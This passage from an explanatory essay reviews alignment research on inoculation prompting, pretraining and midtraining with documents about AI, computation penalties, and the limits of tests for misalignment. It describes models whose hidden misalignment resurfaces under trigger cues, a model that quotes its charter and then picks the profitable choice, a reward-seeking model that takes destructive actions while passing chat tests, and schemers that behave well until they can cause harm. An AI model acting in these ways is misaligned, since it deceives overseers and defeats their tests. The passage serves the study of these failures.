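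In one test, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked their name with the formatting instruction from the 90 examples, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers. The team then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In seven of these, the rate without a system prompt was at most 1%. With the training instruction restored, it was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the character back, although the results varied greatly between random seeds.

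*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that revived more of the suppressed behaviour also produced activations closer to those of the inoculation context. A prompt with the opposite meaning can share many words with the inoculation prompt and may therefore produce similar activations.

Training a model on its own answers sometimes reduces misalignment on other subjects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers on other subjects 21.6% of the time once the prompt was restored. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the rate was 11.6%, and related or opposite prompts no longer had any observed effect. Using the model's own answers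 also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

Adding good data can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then tested them on eight general questions. For GPT-4o, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3% in models trained on only 20% insecure code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better. The rate with the Python prompt was then 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

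The small example can reproduce this pattern. Suppose benign chat data also require a·g + n_chat = 0. With a = 3, the smallest adjustments that fit both datasets give a·g ≈ 0.47, n_chat ≈ −0.47 and n_code ≈ 0.53. The general tendency remains, but a chat-specific exception cancels it. If a coding cue in a chat also activates n_code, the sum rises from zero to about 0.53.

### Adding text about AI to pretraining

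Developers can also change the prior before fine-tuning begins. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For some models, they added synthetic documents (about 1% of the data), such as news articles, stories and research papers, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one.

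| Pretraining text | Scenarios matched by documents | Scenarios without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters more because it covers scenarios the documents did not discuss. Its results suggest that the models learned something broader than the answers to particular questions, although the format was the same throughout. Documents about misaligned AI had no effect in that column, so the evidence is stronger for the beneficial effect than for the harmful one.

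After identical post-training (fine-tuning on conversations and preferences) and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, misaligned choices fell to 34% for the ordinary model and stayed at 9% for the one with extra aligned documents. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well. The method lowered average scores across seven capability tests by two to four percentage points. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, did not use reinforcement learning, and found that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment. The model with extra documents about misaligned AI also behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model, which would not be expected if models simply imitated their training documents.

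Later work mostly adds such documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) reports that models with identical fine-tuning can generalise to different values, depending on how the midtraining documents explained the behaviour in the fine-tuning examples. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* found that training on prompts similar to a blackmail test reduced blackmail but did not improve results on a held-out alignment assessment. Training on documents about the model's principles and stories about admirable AI systems improved alignment, even though they did not resemble the tests.

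In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later data outweigh such a prior. They invented a job in which a model assigns trading ships to routes. In midtraining, the model read about AI dispatchers that either followed a charter of fair rules or chose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples for which both motives gave the same answer, just as "go to doors" and "go to red things" lead to the same place when every door is red. They tested the model on cases where the two motives gave different answers.

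With 190 million tokens of midtraining, a 110-billion-weight model midtrained on text about the charter followed it in 90% of cases, and one midtrained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92%. Midtraining had therefore determined which of two equally good solutions fine-tuning selected. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the other motive. Charter-following fell to 13%, and profit-seeking fell to 46%. The other 98% of the examples still favoured neither motive, so the reversal resembles the effect of the few randomly placed coins in CoinRun.

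The effect of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. When fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further in another model. When written reasoning was on, that model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

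Other results are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tend to disappear when models are trained to reason, and found no clear improvement in more realistic tests. Baines and colleagues also cite the Anthropic work as evidence that some effects survive reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies inoculation during midtraining by tying bad behaviour to an invented token. Here too, the bad behaviour appeared outside that context, including in response to English synonyms for the token.

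These findings may be reconcilable with work by Ji and colleagues (2025), which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites for the claim that later fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour but leaves behaviour learned in pretraining far more intact. The two can both hold if the effect of later training depends on the content of the data. A strong prior can survive a large amount of unrelated data and still be overturned by a few relevant examples. Midtraining may also produce a weaker prior than full pretraining, but this is hard to test because few groups can afford to pretrain large models repeatedly.

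### Penalties on running time and length

Developers can also change the prior by penalizing computation, which targets search and scheming rather than particular values. The penalty can favor one solution over another only if they use different amounts of computation, as they may when a network can stop at an early layer, repeat a block or write out its reasoning. In a standard network, every algorithm uses the same amount, so the penalty has little effect. Developers can use fewer layers instead, but this also rules out any useful computation that needs more sequential steps.

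Suppose a language model gets 60% of problems right by answering directly in 50 tokens and 90% by searching in writing for 2,000 tokens. If a right answer earns 1 and each token costs c, the two methods earn the same when

0.9 − 2,000c = 0.6 − 50c,

which gives c ≈ 0.00015. A smaller charge leaves search in place. A larger one favours the direct answer and costs 30 percentage points of accuracy. The penalty is nearly free on easy problems, where both methods do equally well, but those are also the problems where search has the least to offer.

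A penalty on the length of a model's written reasoning applies only to search done in text. Training could therefore move part of the search into the model's layers, where people cannot read the steps. It could also shorten honest checking along with unwanted planning.

Using the penalty against schemers is harder still. In Carlsmith's illustration, scheming takes about ten extra steps in a network that can perform 10,000. A penalty of one bit per step would make the schemer about a thousand times less probable than an otherwise identical model, but it would also penalise a solution by 1,000 bits if it spent 1,000 extra steps on the task itself. Hubinger worries that strong speed priors select solutions that generalise badly. If so, a developer who uses one may end up with a weaker model than a rival who does not. A mild penalty would harm performance less, but nobody has shown that it would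 be enough to prevent scheming.

### Where developers can check an intervention

All these methods are meant to influence a choice between solutions that the training data do not distinguish. To find out whether a method worked, developers need a test in which the solutions behave differently, such as moving the coin in CoinRun or using shipping cases where the charter and profit conflicted. If two solutions would give the same answers on a test, a model's passing it gives no evidence of which one the model learned.

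The shipping experiment shows how easily a plausible test can fail in this way. One model followed the charter in 90% of cases and another in 13%, yet both described and endorsed it about equally often in conversation. The questions tested knowledge of the rules, which both models had, so the difference in their motives showed up only when they assigned ships.

Testing many answers does not help if they all come from the wrong contexts. If a model gives 100 answers to each of eight questions, none is misaligned, and the answers are independent, one can be 95% confident that the misalignment rate on those questions is below about 0.4%. That bound does not apply to the same questions with a Python cue. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training data, but a developer with billions of mixed examples may not. Training directly on a test can also make it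 useless for detecting misalignment elsewhere, since a model may learn the right answers on the test without changing its behavior in other contexts, as in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

Schemers are the most difficult case. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger counts everything as training until the model meets a situation where it could do catastrophic harm before anyone could correct it. He assumes that a schemer and an aligned model behave identically until then. Fake opportunities to do such harm could distinguish them earlier, but only if the schemer cannot recognise the opportunities as fake.

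Measurements inside the network could also distinguish models that behave alike, but researchers first need to test those measurements on models whose motives they know. They can, for example, train a model to have an unwanted motive and see which methods detect it. Baines and colleagues cite a study by Richard Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to seek reward. The model took destructive actions to get reward, but in chat tests it looked the same as a reference model. Detecting this motive would be some evidence that a measurement works, but a motive that arises unintentionally may look different inside the network.
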